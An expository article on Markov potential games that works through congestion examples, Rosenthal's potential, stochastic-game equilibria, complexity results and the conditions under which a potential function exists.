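# Markov potential games: agents competing over shared resources, and their equilibria

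## How is competition for a shared resource modelled as a game?

A Markov potential game is a mathematical model of several agents (decision-makers such as people, firms or devices) who act repeatedly in a shared environment that their actions change. Unlike most such models, it has a single function called the potential. When any one agent changes its behaviour and the others keep theirs, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. The model combines two older ones. Robert Rosenthal, an American economist, introduced the congestion game in 1973 to describe agents who compete for resources that get worse as more of them pick the same one. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games whose state changes from one round to the next, partly because of what the agents do.

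### Three users and two links

Three users each have a file to send over one of two links, A or B. If k users choose link A, each waits k minutes. Link B is slower, so k users on B each wait 2k minutes. All three users choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

This is a game in the technical sense. It consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every joint action, meaning every combination of their choices. Here each user's payoff is a delay, which the user wants to minimise. No user can identify the best link from the links alone, because the delay on A depends on how many others choose it. There are eight joint actions, but the delays depend only on how many users choose each link, so there are only four splits to consider.

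| Users on A and B | Delay on A | Delay on B | Sum of the three delays | Rosenthal's potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | none | 9 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| 0 and 3 | none | 6 | 18 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 |

A unilateral deviation is a change of action by one agent while all the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent can gain by a unilateral deviation. If all three users are on A, each waits three minutes, and any one of them could wait two by moving to B, so this split is not an equilibrium. If two are on A and one is on B, everyone waits two minutes. A user who moved from A to B would wait four minutes, and the user on B would wait three after moving to A, so this split is an equilibrium. If two or three users are on B, any one of them would wait less by moving alone to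 A, so neither of those splits is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium split is therefore two on A and one on B, which gives three equilibria because any of the three users may be the one on B.

These equilibria are pure, meaning that each user picks one link with certainty. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a set of such strategies from which no agent can lower its expected cost by deviating alone. If every user picks A with probability p, a user on A expects to wait 1 + 2p minutes, since each of the other two is there with probability p. A user on B expects to wait 2(1 + 2(1 − p)) = 6 − 4p minutes. The two waits are equal when p is 5/6, so no user can then gain by changing its probabilities, and this is also an equilibrium. It is a poor one, in which each user expects to wait 2⅔ minutes, because all three pick the same link with probability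 7/12.

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may choose their actions at random. In his terms, one combination of strategies "counters" another if each agent's strategy in the first is the best it could do against the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. He added that different equilibria of the same game can give the agents different payoffs, as they do here.

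### Rosenthal's potential

A congestion game is the general form of this example. There is a list of resources, each with a delay that depends only on how many agents use it. Each agent chooses a set of resources (a route through a road network, say, which is a set of roads) and bears the sum of their delays. Rosenthal proved that every such game has a pure equilibrium, and did it by writing down one function of the joint action a:

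$$\Phi(a)=\sum_{e}\;\sum_{k=1}^{n_e(a)} d_e(k)$$

Here e runs over the resources, $n_e(a)$ is the number of agents on resource e, and $d_e(k)$ is the delay on e when k agents use it. For the two links, the potential is the sum of the delays that users would find on arrival if they reached each link one at a time. The last column of the table lists its values.

When one of the three users on A moves to the empty B, its delay falls from 3 to 2 and the potential falls from 6 to 5. If a second user follows, its delay rises from 2 to 4 and the potential rises from 5 to 7. If the last user also moves, its delay rises from 1 to 6 and the potential from 7 to 12. Each move changes the mover's delay and the potential by the same amount, −1, +2 and +5 in turn. The two changes are always equal because an agent who leaves a resource removes the last term from that resource's sum, which is the delay it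 had there, and an agent who joins a resource adds a new last term, which is the delay it now has.

A pure equilibrium exists because there are finitely many joint actions, so at least one of them minimises Φ. No agent can lower its own delay alone there, since doing so would lower Φ further. The same reasoning gives a crude way to find an equilibrium: let agents make improving moves one at a time, in any order. Every move lowers Φ, so the sequence can't return to an earlier joint action and must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. Starting with everyone on B, Φ falls from 12 to 7 to 5, where no agent can improve by moving alone.

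Φ differs from the total delay. The splits 3-0 and 1-2 both have a total delay of nine minutes, but their potentials are 6 and 7. In this network the equilibrium is also the best split for the group, but the argument doesn't guarantee this. Game theorists measure the worst shortfall with the price of anarchy, which is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay.

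Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned Rosenthal's device into a general theory in 1996. Write $u_i(a_i,a_{-i})$ for the payoff of agent i when it plays $a_i$ and the others play $a_{-i}$. Payoffs are good things, so a delay counts as a negative payoff, and the potential changes sign with it. A function Φ is an exact potential if, for every agent and every unilateral deviation from $a_i$ to $b_i$,

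$$\Phi(b_i,a_{-i})-\Phi(a_i,a_{-i})=u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

A potential can also be defined more loosely. For a weighted potential, an agent's gain equals the change in Φ times a positive constant specific to that agent. If the three users lose different sums of money per minute of waiting, Rosenthal's function, with its sign reversed, is a weighted potential for their losses. For an ordinal potential, the gain and the change in Φ only need to have the same sign. Suppose one user's annoyance grows with the square of its delay. Going from three minutes to two lowers its annoyance by 5 units while the potential changes by 1, and going from two minutes to four raises its annoyance by 12 while the potential changes by 2. No single constant fits both moves, but the signs still agree, which is enough for the improving moves to end at an equilibrium.

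Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse to Rosenthal's result. Every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game: with a suitable list of resources, the same actions yield the same payoffs. If an agent's payoff and the potential always change by the same amount when that agent alone acts, then the difference between them cannot depend on its action. So the payoff splits into the potential plus a dummy term, a part that the agent's own choices cannot affect:

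$$u_i(a)=\Phi(a)+D_i(a_{-i}).$$

In the two-link example, a user's delay equals Rosenthal's potential for all three users minus the potential for the other two alone. For a user on A in the 2-1 split, this is 5 − 3 = 2.

The congestion game has one resource for each joint action, and an agent uses every resource whose joint action contains the action it has picked. All the agents use the same resource only if it belongs to the joint action they take. That resource pays each agent the value of Φ at that joint action, and the others pay nothing. For the dummy terms, the game has another resource for each agent i and each combination of the others' actions. Agent i always uses this resource, and any other agent uses it except when playing its own part of the combination. Agent i is therefore alone on the resource exactly when the others play the combination. The resource pays $D_i$ to a lone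 user and nothing when more agents use it. All these resources are artificial, and their payoffs need not fall as use grows. The theorem is therefore about mathematical form, and a game with an exact potential need not have anything to do with traffic.

### When today's choices change tomorrow's game

So far, each user has chosen only once. But past use affects the current state of real resources, as when queues build up, batteries drain or fish stocks shrink. *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) gives the example of firms that compete for a market over successive periods, where the game in each period depends on chance and on what the firms did in the period before.

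Now each of the three users sends a file in every period, without end, and link A can be up or down. While A is up, the delays are as before. If two or more users take A in the same period, it overheats and is down in the next period. While A is down, all three users have to take B and wait six minutes, and each period A comes back up with probability one half.

The two-link network has become a Markov game, or stochastic game; Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that game theorists favour "stochastic" and reinforcement learning researchers "Markov" for the same object. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley with the first general dynamic model of a game. Its ingredients, in the version that Barakat (2025), in *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL*, lays out, are:

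- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states S (here, A up and A down);
- a finite set of actions for each agent;
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of each next state given the current state and the joint action;
- a reward $r_i(s,a)$ for each agent (here, minus its delay);
- a distribution for the starting state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The word "Markov" refers to the transition probabilities, which depend on the current state and joint action and on nothing earlier. An agent's policy is a rule that gives a probability for each of its actions in each state. It is stationary if the rule stays the same over time, as all policies here do. The value of a joint policy π to agent i, starting from state s, is its expected total reward with each further step of delay shrunk by another factor of γ:

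$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_i(s,a_0)+\gamma\,r_i(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r_i(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right].$$

A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment, while a Markov game with one state is the same game repeated.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the users keep the old equilibrium, in which two take A and one takes B whenever A is up. Let U be a user's total discounted delay starting from a period when A is up, and D the total starting from a period when A is down. Then U = 2 + 0.9D, because two users on A bring the link down, and D = 6 + 0.9(½U + ½D). These give U ≈ 44.8 and D ≈ 47.6.

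If one of the users on A moved to B for good, it would wait four minutes where it used to wait two. But with only one user left on A, the link would never go down, and the mover's total from an "up" period would be 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, less than the 44.8 from staying. The split that was an equilibrium when the users chose once is therefore not one when their choices affect later periods. The new equilibrium has one user on A, who waits one minute per period for a total of 10, and two on B, who have totals of 40 each. Neither user on B gains by joining A, since that would bring back the outages and the total of 44.8.

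If the users are less patient, with γ below 2/3, they give future outages too little weight for the outages to affect their choices, and they go back to two on A and one on B.

### Equilibrium in policies

A Nash equilibrium of a Markov game is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its value by changing only its own policy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its value by more than ε this way. The 2-1 policies above, starting with A up, form an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 4.83, which is about the smallest ε that works. Whether this gap is large depends on the scale. Some researchers multiply every value by 1 − γ, which turns the total into an average per period and shrinks the gap to less than half a minute.

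A stationary equilibrium always exists in a game with finitely many agents, states and actions. Shapley proved this for two agents with exactly opposed interests, and Fink extended it to any number of agents and any rewards, with a separate discount factor for each agent. Fink used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as Nash had for games without states. He mapped each joint policy to the set of joint policies in which every agent responds optimally to the others' policies in the original one, and showed that some joint policy belongs to its own set.

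A later proof, which Barakat sketches and which Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, carry out in full, is more concrete. Let $Q_i(s,a_i)$ be agent i's value if it plays $a_i$ once in state s and then returns to its policy. Let $g_i(s,a_i)$ be the gain from that one change, $Q_i(s,a_i)-V_i(s)$, or zero if there is no gain. Now shift every policy a little towards the actions that would have been better:

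$$\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+g_i(s,a_i)}{1+\sum_{b}g_i(s,b)}.$$

This update is continuous and maps the set of joint policies into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some joint policy unchanged. At that policy all the gains are zero. The value $V_i(s)$ is an average of the $Q_i(s,a_i)$ over the actions in use, so at least one of those actions does no better than the average and has zero gain. The update only divides that action's probability by the denominator. Since the probability doesn't change, the denominator must be 1, so the gains must sum to zero. No agent can then improve by a single change in any state, and by the theory of Markov decision processes, no agent can improve with a longer plan either.

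A congestion game always has a pure equilibrium, but a stochastic game may have no pure stationary equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) describes an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which two agents take turns, each controls a single state with two actions, and the only stationary equilibrium is mixed.

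### Why finding one is hard

When the other agents' policies are fixed, one agent in a Markov game faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with transitions and rewards averaged over what the others do in each state. Garrido-Merchán states this result and notes that the optimal policy of this process is the agent's best response. The user who moved from A to B solved a problem of this kind. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) adds that the agent needs neither memory nor randomness, because a policy that picks a fixed action in each state can do as well as any other, including those that depend on the whole history.

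But that problem depends on the other users' policies, and they are solving their own problems too. Under the 2-1 policies with γ = 0.9, both users on A can do the same calculation, and if both act on it, all three users end up on B and wait six minutes each. Each then finds that a lone user on A would wait one minute. If all three switch to A, that link goes down. Once it is back up, each calculates that with two others on A the link will fail anyway, so it may as well take B and wait two minutes, and all three end up on B again. Each calculation is correct for the policies the others were using, but the others change their policies at the same time.

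Value iteration, the usual method for a single agent, also breaks down with several agents. It starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly improves it by looking one step ahead and choosing the best action. The error shrinks by the factor γ each time. With several agents, "the best action" has to become "an equilibrium of the one-step game", and there may be several. When A is up, the three equilibria of the example differ in who gets A to itself, at 10 minutes against 40, so the state has no definite value to a given user until all the users settle on one equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán points out that the error may not shrink even with a rule for choosing an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues constructed pairs of games that have the same Q-values at equilibrium but different equilibria, so a method that keeps only the Q-values cannot be right about both games.

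The difficulty can be stated precisely using PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, but the proof that it exists follows a path that may be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-agent game without states is among the hardest problems in the class. Such a game is a Markov game with one state and γ = 0, so Markov games are at least as hard. Deng and colleagues showed that finding approximate equilibria of Markov games is also in PPAD, and therefore no harder. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) reached the same conclusion and showed that the problem stays hard when only one agent acts in each state. Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for two agents who take turns, with the discount factor and the permitted error both fixed. Hansen and Nie showed that, with rewards between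 0 and 1 and values averaged per period, finding an equilibrium to within any error ε below about 0.0006 is hard. They also built three-agent games whose rules contain only rational numbers but whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so no algorithm can write it out exactly as fractions.

These results concern the worst case, and a two-state example can still be solved by hand. But they are strong evidence that no method is fast on every Markov game, so researchers look for classes of games with extra structure. Barakat names two classes in which computing an equilibrium is tractable. In the first, two agents have exactly opposed interests, and value iteration works again because the one-step game has a single well-defined value. The second is the class of Markov potential games, which have a single function of all the agents' policies. When one agent alone changes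 its policy, this function changes by exactly as much as that agent's value.

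## When does a game with changing states have a potential function?

Researchers use two definitions of a Markov potential game. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define the potential on the agents' values. The game must have a function Φ of the joint policy and the starting state such that, for every agent i, every starting state s, and every two joint policies π and σ that differ only in agent i's policy,

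$$V_i^{\sigma}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi^{\sigma}(s)-\Phi^{\pi}(s).$$

The policies may be pure or mixed. If the game has one state and γ is 0, this is Monderer and Shapley's exact potential, applied to mixed strategies.

The other definition starts from a stage potential φ(s, a), a function of the current state and joint action. Its expected discounted total, when the game starts in state s and the agents follow the joint policy π, has to serve as the potential:

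$$\Phi^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a_0)+\gamma\,\phi(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\phi(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right].$$

*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (Macua, Zazo and Zazo, 2018) introduced this version for agents who react to the current state, along with tests for continuous actions. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2021) and *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) adopted it for finite games. When an agent deviates, the total of φ over time must change by as much as that agent's value, but φ doesn't have to match the agents' rewards in any particular state.

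### Potential plus dummy term

Values split in the same way as payoffs do in a game without states. When agent i alone changes its policy, its value and Φ change by the same amount, so the gap between them depends only on the starting state and the others' policies, $\pi_{-i}$. That gap is the dummy term, $U_i$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi^{\pi}(s)+U_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s).$$

Conversely, if every agent's value splits in this way, subtracting the equation for one policy from the equation for another removes $U_i$ and gives back the definition. So a game is a Markov potential game exactly when all the values share a common part and differ only by dummy terms.

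This split also settles how the two definitions relate. Any game with a stage potential satisfies the definition on values, because the discounted total is itself a function of the joint policy and the starting state. The stage definition looks stricter, since it also prescribes where Φ comes from. But in a finite game whose agents share one discount factor, every Φ comes from a stage potential. To find it, take the potential in state s and subtract the discounted potential expected in the next state s′:

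$$\phi^{\pi}(s)=\Phi^{\pi}(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

Now replace Φ by $V_i-U_i$. An agent's value minus the discounted value it expects in the next state is its expected reward in the current period, so

$$\phi^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_i(s,a)\right]-U_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[U_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s')\right].$$

The right side depends on agent i's policy only through its action probabilities in state s, which weight the rewards and the next states. The same argument works for every agent, and the left side is the same for all agents. So $\phi^{\pi}(s)$ depends only on the agents' action probabilities in s and is linear in each agent's probabilities. It is therefore the average of some function φ(s, a) over the joint actions, and Φ is the discounted total of this function. The two definitions describe the same finite games.

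Leonardos and colleagues also extend weighted and ordinal potentials to games with changing states, using the change in the deviating agent's value in place of the change in its payoff.

### A potential in every state is not enough

The natural way to look for a potential is to take one state at a time. Suppose the rewards in each state s form a potential game with potential $\phi_s$, so that $r_i(s,a)=\phi_s(a)+u_i(s,a_{-i})$. Mguni (2020), in *Stochastic Potential Games*, defined a whole class of games by this property. Adding up over time gives

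$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_{s_t}(a_t)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t u_i(s_t,a_{-i,t})\right].$$

The first sum is the same for every agent, so it is a candidate for Φ. The second would have to be a dummy term. Agent i cannot affect $u_i$ within a period, but its action today can change tomorrow's state, which can change $u_i$ both directly and through the other agents' actions.

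Leonardos and colleagues built a game with two agents, A and B, and two states, in which each state is a potential game but the whole game is not a Markov potential game. A receives 2 and B receives nothing in state 0, and the rewards are swapped in state 1. In every period, each agent picks 0 or 1. The picks affect only the next state. The game stays in its current state if they match and switches if they differ. Since neither agent can change its current reward, each state is trivially a potential game with $\phi_s=0$.

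Over time, though, the agents have opposite aims. If their pure policies match in state 0, the game never leaves that state, and B gains by changing its pick there. If their policies differ in state 0, A gains by changing its pick, since it then collects 2 in every period. So the game has no pure equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has one, so this game is not a Markov potential game.

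Adding up the agents' gains around a cycle of policy changes shows the same failure. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the game starts in state 0 with both agents picking 0. Suppose also that their picks match in state 1, so the game stays there once it arrives. B gains 18 by switching to 1 in state 0. The picks now differ, so A gains 18 by switching to 1 as well. B then gains 18 by going back to 0, and so does A. Both agents are back where they started, so an exact potential would have to return to its initial value, but the four gains require it to rise by 72. A weighted or ordinal potential is impossible too, because it would also have to rise with each move.

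This is an instance of a general test that Monderer and Shapley devised for games without states and that Zhang, Ren and Li extended to Markov games. In a Markov potential game, the movers' gains over any sequence of unilateral deviations that ends where it began must add up to zero, because each gain equals the change in Φ.

Zhang, Ren and Li applied the test to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state records whether both agents cooperated in the previous period but does not affect the rewards. Each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both betray. If only one betrays, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. Betraying always adds 1 to an agent's own reward, so the number of betrayers is a potential, and the dummy term is −1 if the other agent cooperates and −4 if it betrays.

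Suppose γ = 0.9 and the starting state records cooperation. Agent 1 always betrays, and agent 2 follows a conditional policy of cooperating only after mutual cooperation. Agent 1 gains 8 by switching to the conditional policy. Agent 2 then loses nothing by switching to unconditional cooperation, agent 1 gains 10 by going back to betrayal, and agent 2 gains 9 by going back to the conditional policy. Both agents now have their original policies, but the gains add up to 27 instead of 0, so there is no potential. The dummy term is the same function in both states, but under the conditional policy agent 2's action depends on what agent 1 did before. In a footnote, Zhang, Ren and Li observe that this game satisfies the conditions in Mguni's paper, and that some of that paper's propositions therefore need more consideration.

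Garrido-Merchán lists as a sufficient condition that each agent's reward be a shared reward plus a term in its own action. The exclusive-or game has this form, with a shared reward of zero, and so does the prisoner's dilemma. The condition is sufficient only if the transitions are also restricted.

A game between agents with similar interests can also lack a potential. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. Leonardos and colleagues add a second state in which both receive nothing. If both people choose option 0, they play again in the next period. After any other outcome, the game moves permanently to the second state. The table gives the rewards, a potential for the single-period game, and the agents' values when they repeat their choices with γ = 0.9.

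| Choices of A and B | Rewards to A and B | Single-period potential | Values to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5 and 2 | 4 | 50 and 20 |
| 1 and 0 | −5 and −4 | −6 | −5 and −4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 0 and 1 | −1 and −2 | 0 | −1 and −2 |

One agent changes its choice at each step down the table and in the final step back to the top. The single-period gains to the agents that move are −10, 8, −2 and 4, which add up to zero. Their gains in long-run value are −55, 8, −2 and 22, which add up to −27.

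The algebra shows where the discrepancy comes from. Let A choose option 0 with probability p and B with probability q. The game continues with probability pq, so an agent's value is its expected reward plus γpq times the same value again. Solving for the value gives

$$V_i=\frac{r_i(p,q)}{1-\gamma pq}=\frac{\phi_0(p,q)}{1-\gamma pq}+\frac{u_i}{1-\gamma pq}.$$

Within one period, A's dummy term $u_A=2q-1$ depends only on B's policy. Dividing it by 1 − γpq makes the result depend on p too, because A's policy affects how many periods A collects $u_A$. The second fraction is therefore not a dummy term, and it cannot go into the common potential either, because its numerator differs between the agents.

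The game has no weighted potential either, because no single weight balances every loop. The loop above balances only if B's gains count 1.9 times as much as A's, but if B moves between option 1 and a coin toss instead, the factor has to be about 1.27. The game does have an ordinal potential, $\phi_0$. A's value rises with p exactly when q is above 1/6, B's rises with q exactly when p is above 2/3, and $\phi_0$ rises in both cases too.

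### A potential without one in every state

The converse also fails, because a Markov potential game may contain a state whose rewards have no potential. Leonardos and colleagues start from matching pennies, in which two agents each pick heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the picks match and loses 1 if they differ. In this zero-sum game, one of the agents can always gain 2 by switching, so four switches lead back to the start with a total gain of 8. If the game had a potential, those gains would sum to zero.

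In the next period the agents have no choice, and each receives the other's reward from matching pennies, divided by γ. Discounting cancels the division, so each agent's discounted total over the two periods is its own reward plus the other's, which is zero whatever they picked. The game then moves to a state with an ordinary potential game, whose potential is $\phi_1$. From there it returns to matching pennies with a fixed probability $p_0$ in each period and otherwise stays.

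Starting in that last state, agent i's value is

$$V_i=\frac{r_i}{1-\gamma(1-p_0)-\gamma^3p_0},$$

where $r_i$ is its expected reward there. The denominator is the same for both agents and neither can affect it, so $\phi_1$ divided by it is a potential. The corresponding stage potential equals $\phi_1$ in the last state and zero everywhere else, including in matching pennies, where it does not track the rewards at all. Everything depends on $p_0$ being outside the agents' control. If their actions affected it, the denominator would vary with their policies, as it does in the Battle of the Sexes, and Leonardos and colleagues note that it is then not immediate even to decide whether a potential exists.

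The payback state is artificial, but a more natural case has the same effect. If two states swap the agents' roles and the agents cannot tell the states apart, each agent must act the same way in both, and the gains in one state cancel the losses in the other.

### Conditions that guarantee a potential

Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions, either of which turns a game with a potential in every state into a Markov potential game. The simpler one is that the agents do not affect the transitions, so that $P(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s)$. In that case, the chance of being in state x after t periods is the same under all policies, and agent i's discounted total of $u_i$ is

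$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{x}\Pr(s_t=x\mid s_0=s)\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid x)\,u_i(x,a_{-i}).$$

Agent i's policy does not appear in this expression, so the total is a dummy term and the discounted total of $\phi_{s_t}(a_t)$ is a potential function.

This condition allows a road whose capacity changes with the weather, or a network whose demand follows the time of day. It rules out any resource that agents deplete by using it, since their actions then change the next state. Zhang, Ren and Li, who prove the same result, describe a game that meets the condition as merely a collection of potential games. Agents in such a game don't need to plan ahead, because their actions don't affect future states.

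Their other condition allows any transitions but restricts the dummy terms. Let $W_i$ be agent i's expected discounted total of $u_i$. For every starting state and every state in which agent i acts, the derivatives of $W_i$ with respect to the probabilities of agent i's actions there must all be equal. Because those probabilities add up to one, the effects of moving probability from one action to another then cancel, so the condition amounts to requiring that agent i be unable to change $W_i$. Leonardos and colleagues call it equality of the dummy terms across states, but equality alone is too weak, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. The condition on the derivatives is the one that matters, and since it concerns the whole future, checking it can be as hard as finding the potential directly. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an even vaguer condition, asking only that the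 transitions preserve the alignment of incentives across states.

This condition can fail when agents share a depletable resource. Suppose several boats fish from one stock, and each boat's reward is its own catch, which depends on its own effort and the size of the stock. In each state, the total catch is a potential, and boat i's dummy term is minus the others' catch. If boat i overfishes, the others catch less in later periods, so its $W_i$ changes and the condition fails. The change in the discounted total catch includes every boat's later losses, but the change in boat i's value includes only its own.

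The game among the three users of the overheating link A narrowly fails to be a Markov potential game. Under pure policies, a user's discounted delay depends only on which link it uses and how many users share it, so Rosenthal's construction works with discounted delays in place of one-period delays. With one, two or three users, each user's discounted delay is 10, 44.8 or 48.6 on link A, and 44.8, 40 or 60 on link B. The potential reaches its minimum, 94.8, at the equilibrium, with one user on A and two on B.

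This game has no exact potential function once users can choose mixed policies. Let user 3 always take B, and start with users 1 and 2 on B as well, each facing a total of 60. User 1 moves to A, which lowers its total by 50. User 2 then starts tossing a coin between the links, which raises its total by 3.5. User 1 returns to B, which raises its total by 14.75, and then user 2 returns to B, which raises its total by 25. Both users are back at their original policies, so an exact potential would require these changes to sum to zero, but they sum to −6.75. This happens because the chance of an outage depends on both users' probabilities together, so each user's policy alters how long the others spend in each state. Games like this can still have a potential that is accurate to within some error α. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) develops this idea.

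Some important games meet the condition on the dummy terms. If $u_i$ is a constant c, then $W_i$ is c/(1 − γ) whatever the agents do. With identical rewards the constant is zero, and the potential is the value that the agents share. Boats that pool their catch and divide it equally are therefore playing a Markov potential game, however their fishing affects the stock. Outside this case of common interest, *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) describes the potential assumption as rigid because it restricts the transitions in important ways.

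Zhang, Ren and Li found a case that requires neither identical rewards nor transitions that no agent affects. Each agent has its own local state, which only its own actions change, and chooses its actions based on that state alone. Suppose agent i's reward is φ(s, a) plus a term that depends only on the other agents' states and actions. Agent i cannot influence those states, and the other agents cannot react to agent i's state, so the discounted total of the extra term is a dummy term and φ is a stage potential. Users of a wireless network who each drain their own battery fit this case, but boats that share one stock do not. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses the same separation for games with a fixed number of steps, because a potential for each step is typically easier to verify than one for the values.

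Traffic models often treat travellers as a crowd so large that no single traveller has a noticeable effect on it. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) shows that such a game has a potential if each stage has one and a traveller's transitions may depend on its own action but not on what the crowd is doing. If the crowd does affect the transitions, a symmetry condition on its effects is enough for a potential.

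### Marden's state-based potential games

In 2012 Jason Marden, who works on distributed control, kept the requirement of a potential in every state and instead changed the notion of equilibrium. In distributed control, engineers choose a payoff for each device so that devices acting separately produce a good result for the whole system. *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (2009) proved that, without a state, no budget-balanced design of payoffs can guarantee that the best joint choice is a Nash equilibrium. Letting the payoffs depend on a state removes this limit. *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization* (Li and Marden, 2013) gave a systematic way to build payoffs from local information so that the equilibria coincide with the system's best outcomes.

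*A Strategic Learning Algorithm for State-based Games* (2018), following Marden, defines a state-based potential game as one with a function φ(a, x) of the joint action a and the state x that meets two requirements. In every state, φ is an exact potential for the agents' immediate rewards, and if the agents repeat a joint action, φ never falls as the state changes. If a pair (a, x) maximizes φ, repeating a therefore keeps φ at its maximum in every later state. No agent can raise its immediate reward in any of these states by changing only its own action, since that would raise φ above its maximum. Marden calls such a pair a recurrent state equilibrium.

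Agents in this equilibrium compare only immediate rewards, so it differs from a Nash equilibrium in policies. The exclusive-or game, for example, is a state-based potential game with φ = 0. No agent can change its reward within a period, so every joint action is an equilibrium in Marden's sense. But the game has no pure Nash equilibrium once the agents take future rewards into account.

Marden's requirement on transitions is also hard to meet for a stock that shrinks under heavy fishing and recovers under light fishing. φ must not fall as the stock shrinks under a repeated heavy catch, or as it grows under a repeated light catch. Suppose the boats switch from light to heavy fishing one at a time, and add up what each boat gains from its own switch. The two conditions imply that this sum is no larger when fish are plentiful than when they are scarce. In a real fishery one would usually expect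 the opposite.

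## How does a potential function turn finding an equilibrium into one optimisation problem?

When one agent alone changes its policy, the potential function Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's value. If Φ is at its maximum, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so maximising Φ finds an equilibrium.

The proof needs some care, because Φ depends on the starting state, and a joint policy could do well from one state and badly from another. Take a distribution ρ over starting states that gives every state a positive probability, and average over it:

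$$\Phi_\rho(\pi)=\sum_s \rho(s)\,\Phi^{\pi}(s).$$

This function is continuous, and the set of joint policies is closed and bounded, so $\Phi_\rho$ reaches a maximum at some joint policy π\*. This π\* is a Nash equilibrium. If it were not, some agent could raise its value from some state by changing only its own policy. With the others' policies fixed, that agent faces a finite Markov decision process, which has a policy that is optimal from all states at once. Switching to that policy would raise the agent's value from at least one state and lower it from none. Φ would change by the same amounts, so $\Phi_\rho$ would rise above its maximum, which is impossible.

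At least one equilibrium is also deterministic, or pure. Leonardos and colleagues prove this by starting at π\* and removing the randomness one agent at a time. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent 1 faces a decision process that has a deterministic optimal policy, and it switches to that policy. Its old policy was already optimal, so its value stays the same from every state, and so does Φ. The new joint policy therefore also maximises Φ and is an equilibrium. Repeating this for each remaining agent gives an equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

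The other agents' values may change, and in a game without a potential the argument would then fail. In matching pennies, for instance, neither agent can gain if both toss coins. Agent 1 can switch to always playing heads without lowering its own expected payoff, but agent 2 can then win every round by playing tails. In a potential game, agent 2 could not gain after such a switch, because Φ would still be at its maximum.

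### Equilibria that are not maximisers

An equilibrium need not maximise the potential. Suppose two agents each receive 2 if both choose option 1, but only 1 if both choose option 2, and nothing if their choices differ. Their shared payoff is a potential. Both choosing option 2 is an equilibrium because either agent would lose by switching alone, but the potential there is 1 and its maximum is 2. To reach the maximum, both agents would have to switch together, and an equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent switching alone.

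The mixed equilibrium of the three users and two links is another example. Each user picks link A with probability 5/6, and the expected value of Rosenthal's potential is 5.75. Its minimum, which is the best value because delays are costs, is 5. No user can change the expected potential alone, because each is indifferent between the links. But if one user raised its probability of picking A slightly and another lowered its own by the same amount, the expected potential would fall. Removing the randomness one agent at a time does not preserve the equilibrium. If user 1 always picks A, user 2 expects to wait 2.83 minutes on A and 2.33 on B, so user 2 would do better by always picking B.

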